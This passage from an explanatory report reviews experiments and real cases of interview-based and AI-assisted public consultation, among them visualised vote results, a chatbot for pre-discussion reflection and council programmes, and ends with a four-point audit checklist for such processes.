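The interview made people feel heard, and they said they learned something about the topics from it, but it had no reliable effect on trust, respect or willingness to abide by the decisions. The visualisation clearly increased trust, understanding and respect among people who hadn't given an interview. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the decisions, the measure closest to losers' consent, was smaller and less certain (*p* = 0.06). It didn't make people more curious about the others or more willing to interact with them. Some said they had changed their minds, but neither their ratings of the policies nor their certainty changed reliably.

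The last column matters most to a council that interviews everybody. Among people who had been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust by only 0.18, which is probably about the size of its standard error, so the true effect could be zero. Compared with people who had neither the interview nor the visualisation, those who had both trusted the process 0.37 more, while those who had only the visualisation trusted it 0.71 more. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people may have felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing. But they had also agreed to come back for a second session, while the rest were new recruits, so the groups may have differed from the start.

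Feeling heard also seems to have more than one part. The researchers combined three questions, but the answers correlated poorly with one another. On a seven-point scale, the interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points, and the visualisation barely changed it. The visualisation did more to convince people that their input was valuable. A council may therefore need both to listen to residents and to show them what became of their interviews.

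Some of the 22 participants in follow-up conversations asked for vote tallies, reasons and a chance to vote again. One objected that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. The researchers concede that the condition with neither an interview nor a visualisation may have been artificially weak. A page with the vote count and a written explanation might have raised trust as much as the visualisation did, but the researchers didn't test one.

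The participants were paid online workers, and nothing they voted on would change their own wages or jobs, whereas Ruth may have to look at the turbines for 25 years. All the participants lost, so the experiment can't show whether the visualisation affects losers differently from winners.

The most worrying result is that people placed more trust in votes that had decided nothing. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording convinced them, correctly, that the profiles were genuine. The researchers had nevertheless fixed the result. A dishonest council could do the same, so residents' trust in a process is not evidence that it is trustworthy.

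### Interviews before a discussion

The MIT participants heard recordings but never spoke to one another. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested what a chatbot can do for people who are about to talk. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

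- talking to a chatbot that helped them reflect without trying to change their minds
- writing a reflection on the same questions by themselves
- watching an unrelated video

Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes. A language model scored the messages for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31, in standard deviations) and those that had reflected alone (*d* = 0.27). An effect of 0.31 means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Reflecting alone in writing produced no detectable improvement and left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

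The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, where the difference from the video groups was 0.38. One-sided groups scored about the same in all three conditions, although there were only 88 of them. A council that has already interviewed residents could use their stated positions to seat people who disagree at the same table.

The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards a style the model had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't rule it out. They measured the quality of a short discussion, and did not test whether the groups made better decisions or whether people on the losing side accepted them.

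The experiment supports value interviews only indirectly. The researchers told the chatbot not to interview people. It could ask once for the main consideration behind a view, but then had to move on to what the person knew or was assuming, and how somebody with a different view might reason. Laddering does nearly the opposite, and in the experiment by Austin and colleagues, explaining an opinion may have polarised people slightly. An interviewer preparing residents for a meeting should therefore finish with the chatbot's questions: "Which parts of that do you know, and which are you assuming? How would someone who wants the turbines see it?" The 45-minute guide already includes a question about the best consideration on the other side. The 15-minute version would have to drop a follow-up to make room.

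The results don't justify replacing a discussion with interviews. People who had used the chatbot still moved by an average of 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the discussion, compared with 0.70 in the video condition. Some value records will therefore be out of date by the end of a meeting. I think the best order is to interview residents, hold the meeting, let them amend their records and only then combine the results. Interviews can replace discussion for people who can't attend or won't speak in front of their neighbours.

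### Has anybody decided this way?

A search found no published case in which a public body or company based a binding decision on values recorded in interviews, although a longer search might. The closest examples use online comments, surveys and group sessions.

Engaged California, a state programme, asked people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires what they needed for the recovery. More than 900 people posted over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. In the Los Angeles Times, the state official who established the programme and a scholar who helped design it write that the resulting action plan is shaping decisions about burying power lines, fire-resistant rebuilding standards and faster permits. Both have an interest in presenting the programme as a success, and they don't identify a decision that officials would have made differently without it.

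In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered one question about what would matter most to them if they needed social care. A group of 41 then discussed the subject in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* was written before the residents reached their final conclusions, so it doesn't report a decision by the council.

A smaller project had a more definite result. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, consulted 95 Cambridgeshire residents online about AI in local government and invited 29 of them to a workshop. It says the findings informed the criteria for choosing which projects to fund, though "informed" could mean anything from changing one line of the criteria to rewriting them.

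Companies have also asked the public for advice. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, describes how Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab built a public engagement programme that has since grown to include other companies. He also cites Anthropic's work on Collective Constitutional AI. He names no company decision that followed from interviews, and says that many early efforts to include the public in AI policy were easily kept separate from core governance.

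Gordon (2026), who has helped local governments consult residents for nearly two decades, makes a similar complaint in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*. In his experience, governments reliably gather people's views but are not inclined to act on them. He thinks they gain political power from holding a meeting but very little from analysing the answers. If he is right, better interviews won't help much unless a council commits beforehand to responding.

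### What to audit

Somebody who didn't run the process and has no stake in the result should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. **Can the auditor trace each result to interviews?** The auditor should start from every reason in the decision and look for the interviews behind it, which will expose reasons that nobody gave. They should also start from random interviews and look for each person's main reason in the result. If the process has lost the main reasons of 10 residents out of 100, checking 20 interviews has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of them. In *Talk to the City*, a tool that groups arguments by topic, readers can open a cluster to see the smaller clusters inside it, and one report on the site draws on interview transcripts. In a small village, such transcripts could identify people, so the auditor may need to see more than the public does.

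The auditor should also compare error rates between groups. The UK Department for Transport has a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes that staff have checked. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, even though its prompts left out demographic information.

2. **Can participants correct their records?** With Dembrane, a tool for analysing group conversations, people can challenge the AI's interpretation while they are still in the room, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). A correction should also change the result. Participants in the MIT experiment could dispute their predicted position, but the outcome was already fixed. The auditor can test this by correcting a few records in a copy of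 the data and running the aggregation again.

3. **Do the organisers publish the values they dropped?** The list should include cards they merged, conditions they removed and statements that missed a cut-off, with the number of people behind each one and the reason for dropping it. The woman who wanted her "Religious Adherence" card to apply only to Christians could then have seen that her condition had disappeared.

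4. **Who may overrule the result?** The organisers should name these people before the interviews start, including anyone who can change the ballot, the weights or the wording of a statement. Anyone who overrules the result should have to publish what they changed and why. Residents also need to know how to appeal and who will hear the appeal, which shouldn't be the person who overruled them.
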